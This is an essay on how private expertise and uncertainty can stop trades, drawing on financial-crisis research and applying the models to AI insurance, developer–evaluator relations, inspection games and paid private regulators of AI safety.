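In the example, before the jump, a non-expert's estimate of the asset's value has a typical error (standard deviation) of $500,000, and the estimate of an expert whose signal is right 70% of the time has one of about $458,000. After the jump, these errors rise to $750,000 and $687,000, so the expert is now less sure of the value than the non-expert was before. Yet a good or bad signal now moves the expert's estimate by $300,000 instead of $200,000, while the gains to be shared are still $400,000. To be sure of a sale, a buyer must now offer the seller three quarters of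 those gains instead of half.

The reply assumes that the expert's signal is still right 70% of the time after the jump, which Glode and colleagues don't defend. A shock that makes an asset harder to value may also make experts' methods for valuing it less reliable. If the signal in the example were right only 63% of the time or less after the jump, expertise would be back within the new limit and every deal could go through.

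But the other side would have to know that the expert had become less accurate. Suppose the seller's signal is now right only 60% of the time, but the buyer still believes it is right 70% of the time. The buyer bids $300,000 below the average value, the lowest price that a seller with a 70% signal would accept after bad news. Even after bad news, the seller values the asset at only $150,000 below the average, so he always refuses. The buyer's outdated belief stops every deal, whereas only half would fail if the seller's signal really were right 70% of the time.

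### Why expertise doesn't adjust in time

None of this would happen if firms could reduce their expertise as soon as the spread widened. In the example, they would need to cut it by a third, from 0.2 to 0.133, and their partners would have to see the cut. Firms in the model can't do this because they invest only once. Glode and colleagues accept that real firms adjust, but argue that their result holds as long as the adjustment is slow or costly.

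If high uncertainty lasts, Glode and colleagues expect firms to reduce their expertise gradually, which in practice means employing fewer specialists. This prediction is unusual because most views of what financial experts do, such as helping clients manage risk, imply that more experts are needed when uncertainty is higher. Glode and colleagues cite the layoffs that followed the 2008 crisis as support.

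The layoffs are weak evidence for the model, because almost any theory would predict that banks lay off staff after losing money and customers. The evidence would be stronger if banks had laid off more of the staff who price complex securities than the fall in business could explain. Glode and colleagues give no figures on this.

### Debt that becomes worth investigating

Dang, Gorton and Holmström (2020), in *Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises*, give a rival explanation, which assumes instead that traders have no private knowledge in calm times because the debt they trade is too safe to be worth investigating. Trade is easy because everyone is equally ignorant and knows it. Bad public news then makes the debt worth investigating, and traders start to fear that the other side has investigated it.

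*The Information View of Financial Crises* (Dang, Gorton and Holmström, 2019), a review of the evidence, describes a simple version of this. A lender can pay γ to find out whether a borrower's collateral is sound. If the collateral is worthless with probability q, checking before lending L saves the lender qL on average. The lender doesn't check as long as qL is no more than γ, so the largest loan that can be made without a check is γ/q.

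Suppose a check costs $10,000 and the collateral fails one time in a thousand. The largest loan that wouldn't tempt the lender to check is $10 million. If bad news raises the chance of failure to one in a hundred, that limit drops to $1 million, although the collateral has lost less than 1% of its expected value. A higher interest rate would compensate the lender for the extra risk, but a check would save just as much as before, so the lender would still be tempted to check. This explains why frightened lenders reduce the size of their loans instead of only charging more.

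In a numerical example from the fuller model, a bank owns debt worth 1 and needs to raise 0.3 by selling a claim on it. The buyer can investigate at a cost of 0.001. In normal times the bank can raise the full 0.3. After the worst news, its debt is still worth 0.4, more than it needs, but it can raise only 0.04 without giving the buyer a reason to investigate. A bank that needs the money urgently enough will ask for 0.3 anyway. The buyer then investigates, and refuses nearly 40% of the time.

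That last case is much like the low offer in the trading model, because in both the proposer knowingly accepts a chance of no deal. The theories are also historically related. The 2010 version of the paper by Glode and colleagues built on an earlier bargaining model by Dang and treated expertise as spending that makes later investigation cheaper. If a check in the loan example cost $1,000 instead of $10,000, the largest loan that wouldn't prompt a check would be $1 million even in normal times. Investing in expertise would therefore make a market more fragile under either theory.

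They differ most clearly on which kind of news does damage. In the trading model, a wider spread of possible values can stop deals even if the average value stays the same or rises. A lender gets back no more than he is owed, so he has reason to investigate only the chance of a bad outcome. Dang and colleagues show that a security with a low variance can be more tempting to investigate than one with a high variance. The 2008 crisis can't settle which kind of news matters, because the fall in house prices both lowered the value of mortgage securities and made that value harder to judge.

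### What the 2008 crisis can tell us

Before the crisis, banks raised a lot of money through repo, in which a borrower sells a bond and agrees to buy it back soon, often the next day. A "haircut" is the share of the bond's value that the lender will not lend against. Companies also sold asset-backed commercial paper, which is short-term debt secured on assets such as mortgages. During the crisis, haircuts on some kinds of collateral reached 100%, meaning nobody would lend against them, and the amount of asset-backed commercial paper fell from $1.2 trillion to about $420 billion.

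These figures show lenders refusing to deal at all, as both theories predict, but older theories predict it too. In one, people run from a bank because they expect others to run. In another, people know that some banks will fail but not which, so they withdraw from all of them. Neither of these older theories requires expertise. Gorton studied the five major American banking panics between 1863 and 1914 and found that a panic followed whenever unexpected news of a coming recession exceeded a certain size, and at no other time. This counts against the idea that runs start for no reason. It also suggests that a sudden loss of confidence doesn't require an arms race among experts, since most who ran were ordinary depositors.

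The two theories differ on what traders knew beforehand. Glode and colleagues describe banks full of highly paid specialists in valuing securities, while Dang and colleagues write that no one had invested in the technology for valuing collateral such as subprime mortgage securities. Both may be right about different people. Iorgova and Ross (2022), in *Investor Information and Bank Instability During the European Debt Crisis*, note that the creditors who lent against these securities were not equipped to analyse them and had no reason to. The dealers who created and traded the securities had far more expertise. The trading model may therefore fit deals between dealers, and the model of shared ignorance may fit the much larger flow of short-term loans that paid for them.

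Iorgova and Ross also cite evidence from prices. Until two hedge funds run by the bank Bear Stearns collapsed in the summer of 2007, several kinds of asset-backed securities traded at nearly the same price, although different pools of assets backed them. Their prices then moved apart, as one would expect if investors had started to examine each security. But the trading model can also explain this, because when both sides have signals, buyers all offer the same price in normal times, whatever they know, and offer different prices only when the spread widens.

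Evidence on when people gathered information is more helpful. Brancati and Macchiavelli, whose work Dang and colleagues review, studied banks from 2004 to 2012. At the start of the crisis, more analysts began to cover banks, and their forecasts of bank profits moved closer together. More precise forecasts also raised the apparent default risk of the weakest banks, but not in normal times. This fits a sudden burst of investigation better than expertise built up in advance. It doesn't directly contradict the trading model, because the model concerns information a trader keeps private, while these analysts publish their forecasts. The fall in expert employment that the model predicts would also come later.

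Iorgova and Ross measured how much investors investigated companies by how widely the prices of credit default swaps, which pay out if a company defaults, varied between companies. Just after the bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the variation among financial companies was 22 times its 2006 average, while among other companies it had roughly doubled. They treat this as a sign that investors were working out which banks were in trouble. The variation would also have grown without extra investigation if the banks' true risks had diverged, so the measure can't easily distinguish between these two explanations.

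A study of European certificates of deposit (short-term debt that banks sell to large investors) by Pérignon, Thesmar and Vuillemey raises a problem for both theories. It found no general freeze between 2008 and 2014, but the banks that lost their funding were those whose performance later got worse. In Akerlof's market, and in the trading model with an informed seller, the owners of good assets drop out. Here the weak banks lost access instead, which suggests that the lenders were the informed side and used what they knew to refuse bad risks. However, the interest rates that banks paid hardly changed with their risk, as Dang and colleagues would expect.

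Money market funds, which hold short-term debt and let investors withdraw at a fixed price, showed a similar pattern in the European debt crisis of 2011. Gallagher and colleagues counted visits to the funds' official filings on the website of the American markets regulator. Visits were few before June 2011, then rose sharply, almost entirely for funds whose investors were mainly institutions. Those funds also lost the most money to withdrawals. This is good evidence that bad news prompts investors to investigate, but weaker evidence for the fear that both theories rely on, because those who left were mostly informed, and the investors who might have feared them largely stayed.

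If ignorance keeps a market going, secrecy should calm a crisis. During the banking crisis of 1933, New York's regulators stopped publishing the balance sheets of the banks they supervised, while the national regulator went on publishing. Anderson and Copeland found that deposits at the New York state banks rose. This is hard to reconcile with the theory that people run because they can't tell weak banks from strong ones. If that theory were right, less information should have made the crisis worse.

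But publishing information can also help. By Iorgova and Ross's measure, America's 2009 stress tests (official estimates of how each bank would cope with a deep recession) substantially reduced investigation, while early European tests increased it. Their explanation is that a credible test gives everyone the same information and leaves little to find out in private. A credible test would also help in the trading model, because a public finding that narrows the spread makes private knowledge less valuable.

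### Can expertise also bring trade back?

Kurlat, whose ratio compares the social value of a little more expertise with its private value, gives a third view of what expertise does to trade. The ratio is

r = η(1 − (1 − f)/α),

where f is the share of bad assets among those traded, α is what banks get back on average for each dollar they invest, and η is the percentage rise in sales of good assets when banks have 1% more money. If banks earn high profits although many of their purchases turn out badly, they must be paying very little for the good assets. Many owners of good assets will then be refusing to sell, and one more sale creates a lot of value.

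For junk bonds in the late 1980s, Kurlat's 2016 draft has f = 0.09, α = 1.046 and η = 1.13, which gives a ratio of about 0.15. The ratio was 0.18 in a 2017 version and is 0.16 in the published article, so the estimate has been fairly stable.

A ratio above zero doesn't show that expertise is safe when uncertainty jumps. In Kurlat's model, more expertise always leads to more sales of good assets, so his formula can't detect expertise that stops those sales, whatever data is used. The model also has only one level of uncertainty. In the trading model with jumps, the ratio would be negative for the expertise that firms acquire beyond the safe level, because that expertise adds nothing in normal times and stops half the deals after a jump.

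The two models predict opposite effects on trade mainly because different people gain expertise in each. The owners in Kurlat's model already know whether their assets are good, so a bank that learns more narrows the gap in knowledge. In the trading model, nobody knows anything at first, so expertise creates a gap. Whether more expertise makes a market more fragile therefore depends on whether the side that acquires it started out knowing less than the other side.

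The prices traders paid before the crisis would test the arms race explanation more directly. If Glode and colleagues are right, expert dealers should have got better terms than amateurs in calm times, when their threat to refuse a deal was working. If Dang and colleagues are right, expertise should have made little difference to the terms of short-term debt until the bad news came, because nobody had yet found it worth using.

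## Does the trading model describe AI developers and their evaluators?

Nobody appears to have published an application of the trading model to AI evaluation, so the mapping below is new and has not been tested against data. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) comes closest. It models investment institutions that use AI to beat the market. In its equilibrium, an institution that adopts AI earns no surplus and one that gives it up falls behind, so spending on AI keeps growing without improving anyone's net return. The spending cancels out much as it does between traders. The model differs from AI evaluation in that its investors use AI as a tool rather than trying to judge it.

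### What changes hands, and who names the terms

The trading model needs something of uncertain value, a party that names the terms, and a party with private knowledge that accepts or refuses them. Several of a developer's relationships have roughly this form:

| Relationship | What changes hands | Who usually names the terms | Gains from trade | Value spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale to a customer | Use of the system, with most of the risk | The developer | What the customer gains beyond the cost of supply | Its worth if it works reliably, less its worth if it doesn't |
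| Insurance | The risk of future claims | The insurer | What the insured would pay above its expected claims | Expected claims on a risky system, less those on a safe one |
| Approval | Permission to release, in return for safeguards | The regulator | The benefits of release | The harm from a dangerous system, less that from a safe one |
| Access for an evaluator | A look inside, in return for a credible assessment | The developer | Faults found early, and customers' trust | What a good report is worth to the developer, less what a damaging one is |

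The trading model fits insurance best. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a Washington think tank paper, describes a problem much like Akerlof's. A company knows which AI models it runs and how closely its staff check them, but its insurer mostly doesn't. The companies with the riskiest uses are also the most willing to pay for cover.

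Suppose a company's AI will lead to claims of either $1 million or $2 million, with equal probability, and the company would pay $0.4 million more than its expected claims for insurance against them. Its own tests are right 70% of the time. After a good result, it expects claims of $1.3 million and will pay a premium of up to $1.7 million. After a bad result, it expects $1.7 million and will pay up to $2.1 million. The insurer earns $0.2 million on average whether it charges $1.7 million or $2.1 million, so it loses nothing by charging $1.7 million, which the company accepts after either result.

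If the spread grows by half, claims are either $0.75 million or $2.25 million. The average hasn't changed, but a company with good news will now pay at most $1.6 million, which would leave the insurer $0.1 million. The insurer makes more by charging $2.2 million, so the companies with good news go without cover.

The trading model fits an ordinary sale of access less well. The owner of a good car refuses a low price because he would rather keep the car, but a developer that sells access keeps the system anyway, so knowing that the system is good gives it no reason to turn away a paying customer. Kartik and Zhong (2026), in *Lemonade from lemons*, study an informed buyer and distinguish cases where the seller's cost rises with the value of the good, which involve adverse selection, from cases where the cost is constant and the seller has the ordinary problem of a monopolist choosing a price.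 Most AI subscriptions are probably close to the second case, because serving a customer who gains a lot costs about as much as serving one who gains little.

Adverse selection is more likely when the developer gives up something that is worth more if the system is good, such as a share in the company, an exclusive licence or scarce computing power. It can also arise more slowly if customers won't pay enough to cover the cost of a careful developer's safety work.

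Approval differs from a sale because the regulator can't charge more for a riskier system. It can only add conditions, and the kind of condition determines which developers withdraw. A duty to compensate victims costs the developer of a dangerous system the most, so it discourages the developers the regulator wants to discourage. A long delay hurts the developer of the most valuable system the most. Only the delay is likely to produce adverse selection, and only if the valuable systems are also the safe ones.

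A regulator also has little use for expertise as a bargaining threat. Developers and their critics may still hire experts to persuade it, which would make approval more like the arbitration of police pay than like trade between banks. Uncertainty that both sides share never stops a deal in the trading model, but a regulator whose job is to prevent disasters may reject a system simply because nobody knows what it can do.

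The trading model fits evaluator access least well. The developer usually sets the terms, and Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. A skilled evaluator is more likely to find something damaging, so a nervous developer may offer it less time or a narrower scope, much as a buyer in the model makes a low offer to a better-informed seller. But an evaluator doesn't want the system for itself and gains nothing by refusing a good one. It produces information for other people, a role that doesn't exist in the basic trading model.

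### When the roles are fixed

Traders in the model spend equally on expertise because each expects to make the offer half the time. Insurers and their clients don't alternate roles. A company that always responds to the insurer's offer keeps the whole return on its expertise, σ per deal instead of ½σ. An insurer that always makes the offer gains nothing on average from having expertise, which would also make some deals harder to close.

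When roles are fixed, only one side has a reason to invest. In the running example (σ = 1 and Δ = 0.2, in millions of dollars), total spending falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and the responder gains 0.2 per deal at the other side's expense.

The danger from a jump in uncertainty grows slightly. A firm that responds in every deal earns more from its expertise in normal times, so it gives up more by holding back. If a jump would raise the spread by 50%, the firm will take the risk when the probability of a jump is below 21%, compared with 17% when the roles alternate.

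### When nobody can see how much the other side knows

In the trading model, both sides know each other's level of expertise, but this is often untrue of AI. CSIS cites a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's insurance market, which found that insurers can't always tell whether a client uses AI. Developers' models are no easier to assess. Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking abilities. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that such restrictions, together with public benchmarks that are too easy, leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk."

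*Knowing your Lemon before you Dump It* (Pavan and Tirole, 2025) analyses a seller who can secretly investigate an asset before deciding whether to sell it. Because buyers compete, they pay the asset's expected value given that she is willing to sell it. If they expect her to have investigated, they suspect a lemon and pay less. At a lower price, she loses more if she sells a good asset by mistake, so she has more reason to investigate. When the gains from trade are large, the buyers' expectation can therefore be self-fulfilling. The same market may have frequent trade with little investigation or infrequent trade with heavy investigation, and it can switch abruptly between the two.

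The seller is worse off when buyers expect her to have investigated, even if investigating costs her nothing, so she would like to seem too busy or too ignorant to have looked. Traders in the original model want to seem expert, up to a limit, because a buyer who stands to gain from the deal will pay extra to avoid a refusal. Competing buyers have no such gain to give up. A developer or insured company might therefore benefit from a reputation for expertise when it bargains with one powerful counterparty, but suffer from it in a competitive market.

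Pavan and Tirole also find that a seller gains little by proving how thoroughly she investigated if she doesn't reveal the result. By that logic, a developer that publishes how many hours it spent on testing, but not what it found, shouldn't expect better terms. In one version of their model, suspicion alone stops trade, even though the seller has investigated nothing and both sides know they would gain from trading. The buyer would take any attempt to sell as a sign that the seller had secretly found a fault, so the seller expects a very low price and doesn't try.

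### When the terms cannot adjust

Expertise helps in the trading model because the other side improves its offer to avoid a refusal. AI developers seldom seem to improve their offers to customers for this reason. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and CSIS reports that other developers' terms are comparable, with an exception for some intellectual property claims. Even large companies often accept liability terms that they would refuse from other suppliers, because there are so few frontier developers.

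If every customer gets the same terms, expertise can't win a customer a better price, but it can still help the customer decide whether to buy and how to use the system safely. The argument that customers are in an arms race is therefore weaker in this market than among banks, and more of what customers spend on testing is probably useful.

A jump in uncertainty does more damage when terms are rigid, though. In the insurance example, suppose the premium is stuck at its old level of $1.7 million. After the spread widens, companies with good news will pay only $1.6 million, so they leave. Those with bad news stay and cost the insurer an average of $1.8 million each. The insurer then loses money on its policies and stops selling them, so no deals survive, compared with half when it could change its premium.

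Some insurers are now preparing to refuse to insure AI risks, whatever the premium. This doesn't follow from the basic trading model, in which half the deals always survive. Rigid premiums are one possible explanation. Another, which CSIS emphasises, is that thousands of businesses rely on the same few AI models, so a single fault could lead to thousands of claims at once. An insurer might refuse to cover that risk even if it knew as much as its clients. The refusals are therefore weak evidence that private knowledge is stopping the deals.

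### Harm to outsiders, and tests that fix things

Glode, Green and Lowery count every failed deal as a loss, which is right only if the deal would not have harmed anyone outside it. CSIS describes AI risks passing from developers to their customers, and then to small firms and consumers who have no claim under the developer's contract.

Suppose that low-value systems are the dangerous ones and that each one sold does $0.7 million of harm to outsiders. When every deal goes through, half the systems sold are dangerous, so the gain of $0.4 million per potential deal comes with $0.35 million of harm. After a breakdown, only developers with bad news sell, so half the deals disappear and 70% of the systems still sold are dangerous. The gain per potential deal falls to $0.2 million, but the harm falls only to about $0.25 million, which turns a small net benefit to society into a small net loss.

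A breakdown is a poor safety measure when the safer sellers are the ones that leave, because it removes half the gains but less than a third of the harm. If each dangerous system did more than $0.8 million of harm, society would be better off with no sales, and keeping trade going, the goal in the original model, would be a mistake.

The assumption that expertise has no social value is also at least partly false for AI. Fixes like those that followed the British and American government tests raise the gains from trade, which offsets a wider spread. In the running example after the jump, deals fail because eσ is 0.3 while Δ is 0.2. If fixes prompted by testing raised the total gain per deal from $0.4 million to $0.6 million, every deal would succeed again, even if only the developer saw the test results. Nobody has measured what the fixes are worth, so it is unclear how often they would be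 enough.

Brundage and colleagues add that evaluators who work with several developers can compare them and spread good practice, and that one shared audit can save each customer the cost of commissioning its own. That saving depends on customers seeing the result.

### A second private expert

Suppose that a customer worried about a developer's private knowledge hires its own expert. In the trading model this makes a deal less likely. As Glode and colleagues showed, trade is then certain only if the customer offers a common price, m + e_sσ, whatever its own test has found. After a bad result, the customer thinks the system is worth m − e_bσ + 2Δ to it (e_s is the developer's expertise and e_b the customer's). It will pay the common price only if

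2Δ ≥ σ(e_b + e_s).

The full condition given earlier is stricter than this minimum requirement. Both depend on the sum of the two sides' expertise, so a customer's expertise doesn't offset a developer's.

With the running example's figures in normal times, a developer whose tests are right 60% of the time can be sure of a deal only if the customer's tests are right at most about 59% of the time. If the developer's tests are right 70% of the time, a deal is certain only if the customer has no expertise. A customer whose private tests were right 90% of the time would lose $0.2 million by paying the common price after a bad result, so it would bid less, and a developer with a good result might refuse.

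Several customers who each test in private may not do better. *The (Mis)use of Information in Decentralised Markets* (2025) examines a seller who faces a growing number of buyers with private signals about quality. If a buyer's signal can come arbitrarily close to proving that the quality is high, the total gains eventually rise with the number of buyers, towards the level they would reach if everyone knew the quality. Otherwise, they eventually fall towards the level they would reach if the buyers knew nothing.

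Completing a task nearly proves that a system has a capability, but behaving well in tests can't prove that it is safe. If the result applies to AI, a hundred customers could each pay for a private safety test and together create no more value than if none of them had tested.

### What a public report changes

A report that both sides see works differently because neither can use it as a private advantage. The following calculation adds such a report to the trading model. The customer still makes the offer, which fits an insurer's quote or a large buyer's tender better than a fixed-price subscription. The developer's own test is right 70% of the time. An evaluator publishes a finding before the customer and developer bargain, and the evaluator's errors are unrelated to the developer's.

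Write H for good news from the developer's own test. To be sure of a deal, the customer must offer E(v|H), the average value after good news. Its average gain is then E(v) + 2Δ − E(v|H). A low offer earns it the full 2Δ, but only when the developer has bad news, which happens with probability 1 − P(H). The customer therefore makes the high offer if

2Δ·P(H) ≥ E(v|H) − E(v).

The left side is what the customer loses by giving up on developers with good news, and the right side is what it overpays on average to include them. All three quantities depend on what the report found. After the jump, with σ = 1.5 and Δ = 0.2, they come to:

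| Public report | Loss from giving up on good news | Overpayment needed to include it | Does every deal succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.300 | No |
| 90% accurate, favourable | 0.264 | 0.082 | Yes |
| 90% accurate, unfavourable | 0.136 | 0.159 | No |
| 95% accurate, favourable | 0.272 | 0.042 | Yes |
| 95% accurate, unfavourable | 0.128 | 0.089 | Yes |

With the 90% report, the value is high with probability 90% after a favourable finding. Good news from the developer's own test raises this only to about 95%, so the developer's private knowledge adds little. After an unfavourable finding, good news raises the probability more, from 10% to about 21%. But good news is also rarer in this case, since only 34% of these developers have it, so the customer loses less by giving up on those who do.

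A favourable finding restores every deal if the report is at least 68% accurate, but an unfavourable one has to be at least 92% accurate. The share of deals lost, averaged over both findings, shows that a mediocre report can also do damage:

| Accuracy of the public report | Deals lost in normal times | Deals lost after the jump |
|---|---|---|
| No report | None | 50% |
| 60% | 23% | 50% |
| 70% | 21% | 21% |
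| 80% | 19% | 19% |
| 90% | None | 17% |
| 95% | None | None |

In normal times, an unfavourable report of middling accuracy makes the customer pessimistic enough to bid low, but it doesn't make the developer's private knowledge worthless. This happens only because the example gives the developer the most expertise it can have without losing deals. If its own tests were right 60% of the time, no report of any accuracy would stop a deal in normal times.

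Earlier work on Akerlof's market also gives mixed results. Levin (2001), in *Information and the Market for Lemons*, finds that making private information public improves trade whenever demand falls as the price rises, while better information for sellers alone can help or hurt. But *Buyer Information and Adverse Selection* describes cases where a signal that all buyers see reduces the volume of trade and total welfare, because it divides the goods into groups that trade separately. So publishing a report is not enough by itself, and its accuracy matters.

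A report could also restore trade by confirming what the developer already knows. If an evaluator verified and published the developer's own test result, no private knowledge would remain and every deal would succeed, even though that test is right only 70% of the time. With an independent test of the same accuracy, 21% of deals would still fail after the jump. Verified access to the developer's results may therefore help the deal more than a new test would, but independent testing is better for people outside the deal, who need to know whether the system is dangerous.

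A result counts as "public" here if both sides of the deal see it, even if nobody else does. For example, the reinsurer Munich Re sells a policy that pays out if a client's AI tool performs worse than the accuracy or error rate that Munich Re and the client agreed on.

### Would the informed side publish anyway?

If published results help deals succeed, companies might supply them without an evaluator or a regulator forcing them to. Glode, Opp and Zhang (2018), in *Voluntary disclosure in bilateral transactions*, show conditions under which they would. Their model also has a take-it-or-leave-it offer, but the informed side can commit in advance to disclosing part of what it knows, and others can check afterwards that it told the truth. The informed side always chooses to disclose enough for every worthwhile deal to succeed.

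One of the trading model's examples applies to AI with a change of units. A system is worth between $1 million and $2 million to a customer, with every value in that range equally likely. Only the customer knows the value, and supplying the system costs the developer $0.5 million. The developer's most profitable price is $1.25 million, which a quarter of customers refuse. Customers could instead commit to revealing truthfully whether the system is worth more or less than $1.25 million to them. The developer would then charge $1.25 million to those who value it more and $1 million to the rest, and everyone would buy. The customer's average gain would rise from about $0.28 million to $0.31 million, and the developer's from $0.56 million to $0.69 million. If customers revealed the exact value, the developer would charge that amount and they would gain nothing.

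The informed side therefore prefers a coarse disclosure to a precise one. Glode, Opp and Zhang suggest that this preference may help explain why rating agencies such as Moody's use a few broad grades when the issuer of a security pays for the rating, but offer continuous scores when investors pay.

This result seriously challenges the idea that a jump in uncertainty will stop deals for long, since the informed side is able to restart them and has reason to. But it requires disclosures that others can later prove true or false, and it assumes there is no random error. AI test results contain plenty of error, and a system that later causes harm may have passed its tests without any deception. Where outsiders can't check a developer's claims, a trusted evaluator may have to provide the verification that the theory assumes.

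The motive to disclose also appears late. When every deal succeeds, the informed side in that model prefers to reveal nothing, because its private knowledge earns it a good price. In the public-report calculation, a 95% accurate report would cut the developer's average gain per deal from $0.2 million to about $0.04 million in normal times, but raise it from zero to about $0.07 million after the jump. The developer would resist the report until deals began to fail, so someone would need to build the test before then.

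## Will evaluators invest in better tests, and how do developers respond?

A good test costs money to build, and whoever builds it needs something in return. How much the test achieves depends on what developers do once they know about it. Game theorists study this problem with inspection games, in which one party is supposed to follow a rule and another has limited means of checking. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the field to arms control in the 1960s and surveys later uses in auditing, insurance and environmental monitoring.

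### The inspection game

Suppose a developer can either do all its safety work or save $2 million by cutting corners. If an evaluator catches it cutting corners, it loses $10 million. An inspection costs the evaluator $1 million and detects half of all violations. Catching a violation is worth $8 million to the evaluator, in fees or reputation. Each side chooses without seeing what the other does.

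In the only Nash equilibrium, both sides choose at random, because no fixed pair of choices is stable. If the evaluator always inspected, a developer that cut corners would lose 3 on average, so it would stop. With nothing to find, the evaluator would then do better not to inspect. Without inspections, the developer would cut corners again, which would make inspecting worthwhile.

Let q be the probability of an inspection. If the developer cuts corners, the evaluator catches it with probability q/2, so cutting corners gains the developer 2 − 10 × q/2, or 2 − 5q, on average. When q = 0.4, this equals the gain from complying, which is zero. The developer would always comply if q were higher and never comply if q were lower. Let v be the probability of a violation. An inspection gains the evaluator 8 × v/2 − 1, or 4v − 1, on average, which is zero when v = 0.25.

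In general, if the developer gains b by cutting corners and pays a penalty L when caught, and if an inspection costs k, detects a share d of violations and earns R for each catch, then

q = b/(dL) and v = k/(dR).

The penalty L appears only in the formula for inspections, because the developer's payoffs determine how often the evaluator inspects. How often the developer violates depends on the evaluator's payoffs.

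| Change | Chance of an inspection | Chance of a violation | Chance of an undetected violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 25% | 20% |
| The penalty doubles to 20 | 20% | 25% | 22.5% |
| Detection becomes certain | 20% | 12.5% | 10% |
| A catch is worth 16 | 40% | 12.5% | 10% |

Doubling the penalty doesn't change the number of violations, but it slightly raises the number that go undetected because the evaluator puts less effort into testing. The political scientist George Tsebelis developed this paradox for crime and policing. *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) calls the mistake of overlooking it the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". Someone deciding whether to go out can treat the chance of rain as given because rain doesn't respond to the decision, but a driver deciding whether to speed faces police who do respond. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis,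 1990) applies the argument to criminal penalties generally. Tsebelis later obtained the same result from two richer models, one in which both sides lack information and one with more choices. *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993) also discusses models that lead to other conclusions.

Less frequent inspection only partly cancels out the benefit of better detection. The evaluator inspects half as often, but violations also halve, provided the better test costs no more to run. If certain detection cost 2 per inspection instead of 1, violations would return to 25%. A new test reduces violations only if it lowers k/d, the cost of finding each one.

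But the evaluator has little reason to pay for such a test. In equilibrium it expects to earn the same whether or not it inspects, and it earns nothing when it doesn't, so its average profit is zero with either test. The new test deters the violations it would have been paid to find. An evaluator that earns money only from catching violations will therefore invest too little in better tests, whereas traders in the arms race buy too much expertise because it wins them a better price. A public institute that cares about reducing violations would still gain from the new test, which halves them.

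### Promising to inspect

The paradox of penalties depends on the evaluator being unable to commit to a strategy in advance. Avenhaus and colleagues discuss "leadership", in which the inspector announces a strategy and must follow it. In the example, an evaluator that credibly promised to inspect slightly more than 40% of the time would stop all violations, at a cost of about 0.4 per developer. Doubling the penalty would then help, because promising to inspect slightly more than 20% of the time would be enough. Making detection certain would reduce the cost by the same amount.

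But an evaluator that keeps this promise never catches anyone. If it is paid only for catches, it loses 0.4 on every developer and would do better to break the promise, so someone has to pay it for inspections that find nothing.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same game to train AI models. A solver model answers a question, and an auditor model decides whether to challenge the answer. In equilibrium, a harsher penalty for the solver again reduces auditing and leaves the solver's error rate unchanged. The paper's formula also includes the auditor's loss from false alarms. If each inspection of a compliant developer in the example lowered the evaluator's payoff by an extra 1, the violation rate would be 22% instead of 12.5% when inspections always detect violations.

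Agarwal and colleagues point out that learning systems needn't settle at this equilibrium, so they built a program that keeps changing the rewards as the two models adapt. They tested it on programming problems with a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B. The solver could either write code or decline, and the auditor could either write a test meant to break the code or decline. At the start, 62% of the solver's responses were wrong code. This fell to 29% after training with changing rewards. It stayed near 60% in two versions with fixed rewards and in one that trained only the solver.

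On 400 problems from a different benchmark, the adaptively trained solver gave wrong code 57% of the time, against 84% for one of the fixed-reward versions. This was partly because it declined more often, and it also solved fewer problems. Agarwal and colleagues ran each version only once, and their main comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a harsher penalty. The experiment supports the paradox less strongly than it supports the need to adjust incentives as both sides learn.

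### Paying regulators for catches

Clark and Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. A government would set safety targets and license private regulators, and AI companies would have to hire one to show that they meet the targets. Competition is supposed to push the regulators to invent better tests. A practical question for these markets is who should pay for inspections that find nothing.

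*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models whether private regulators would invest in better tests. Each regulator first chooses its quality. A high-quality regulator invests in tools and skilled staff, and in the main example it detects 60% of unsafe companies. A low-quality regulator detects none, but it earns 1 more per company by saving that expense. The government can't tell the two types apart, and paying every regulator the same amount wouldn't change which quality they choose.

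The companies see their regulator's quality before they decide whether to work safely. They can always work safely, never work safely, or work safely only under a high-quality regulator. Companies race for a large prize, and an unsafe company is faster but risks a disaster that would lose it the prize. A regulator that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a safe one.

Bova and colleagues compare two ways for the government to pay. A "bounty incentive" pays the regulator only for catching unsafe companies. A "vigilant incentive" always pays, except when the government discovers that the regulator missed an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2, regulators earn the following:

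| What the companies do | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always work safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never work safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Work safely only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With a bounty of 1.2, low quality always pays a regulator better, because the bounty doesn't cover the cost of high quality even when every company is unsafe. A larger bounty fails as well. A bounty of 2 would earn a high-quality regulator a profit of 0.2 while companies were unsafe, but the companies would notice the improvement and start to work safely. With no unsafe companies to catch, the regulator would lose 1 and stop investing, and the companies could go back to working unsafely.

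In the inspection game, evaluators who are paid for catches keep inspecting some of the time, because developers can't predict inspections and occasionally get caught. In Bova and colleagues' model, companies can see the regulator's quality, so they are fully deterred and regulators earn no bounty. Hiding that quality wouldn't help much on these figures. By the inspection game's formula, a bounty of 2 would keep regulators investing only while at least 83% of companies were unsafe. Lowering that threshold to 10% would take a bounty of nearly 17.

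The vigilant incentive works because it pays for deterrence. When companies work safely only under a high-quality regulator, such a regulator keeps its payment and a low-quality one loses it. High quality is the better choice if

g > (r_l − r_h)/(1 − p_l²),

where g is the payment, r_l and r_h are a low- and a high-quality regulator's earnings without it, and p_l is the share of unsafe companies that a low-quality regulator detects. (The share is squared because, in effect, a regulator must catch both of two competing unsafe companies to keep its payment.) With the model's figures, g only has to exceed 1, the extra cost of high quality. If low-quality regulators could detect half of unsafe companies, g would have to exceed 1.33, since they would more often keep the payment without having earned it.

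### What happens when regulators and companies learn

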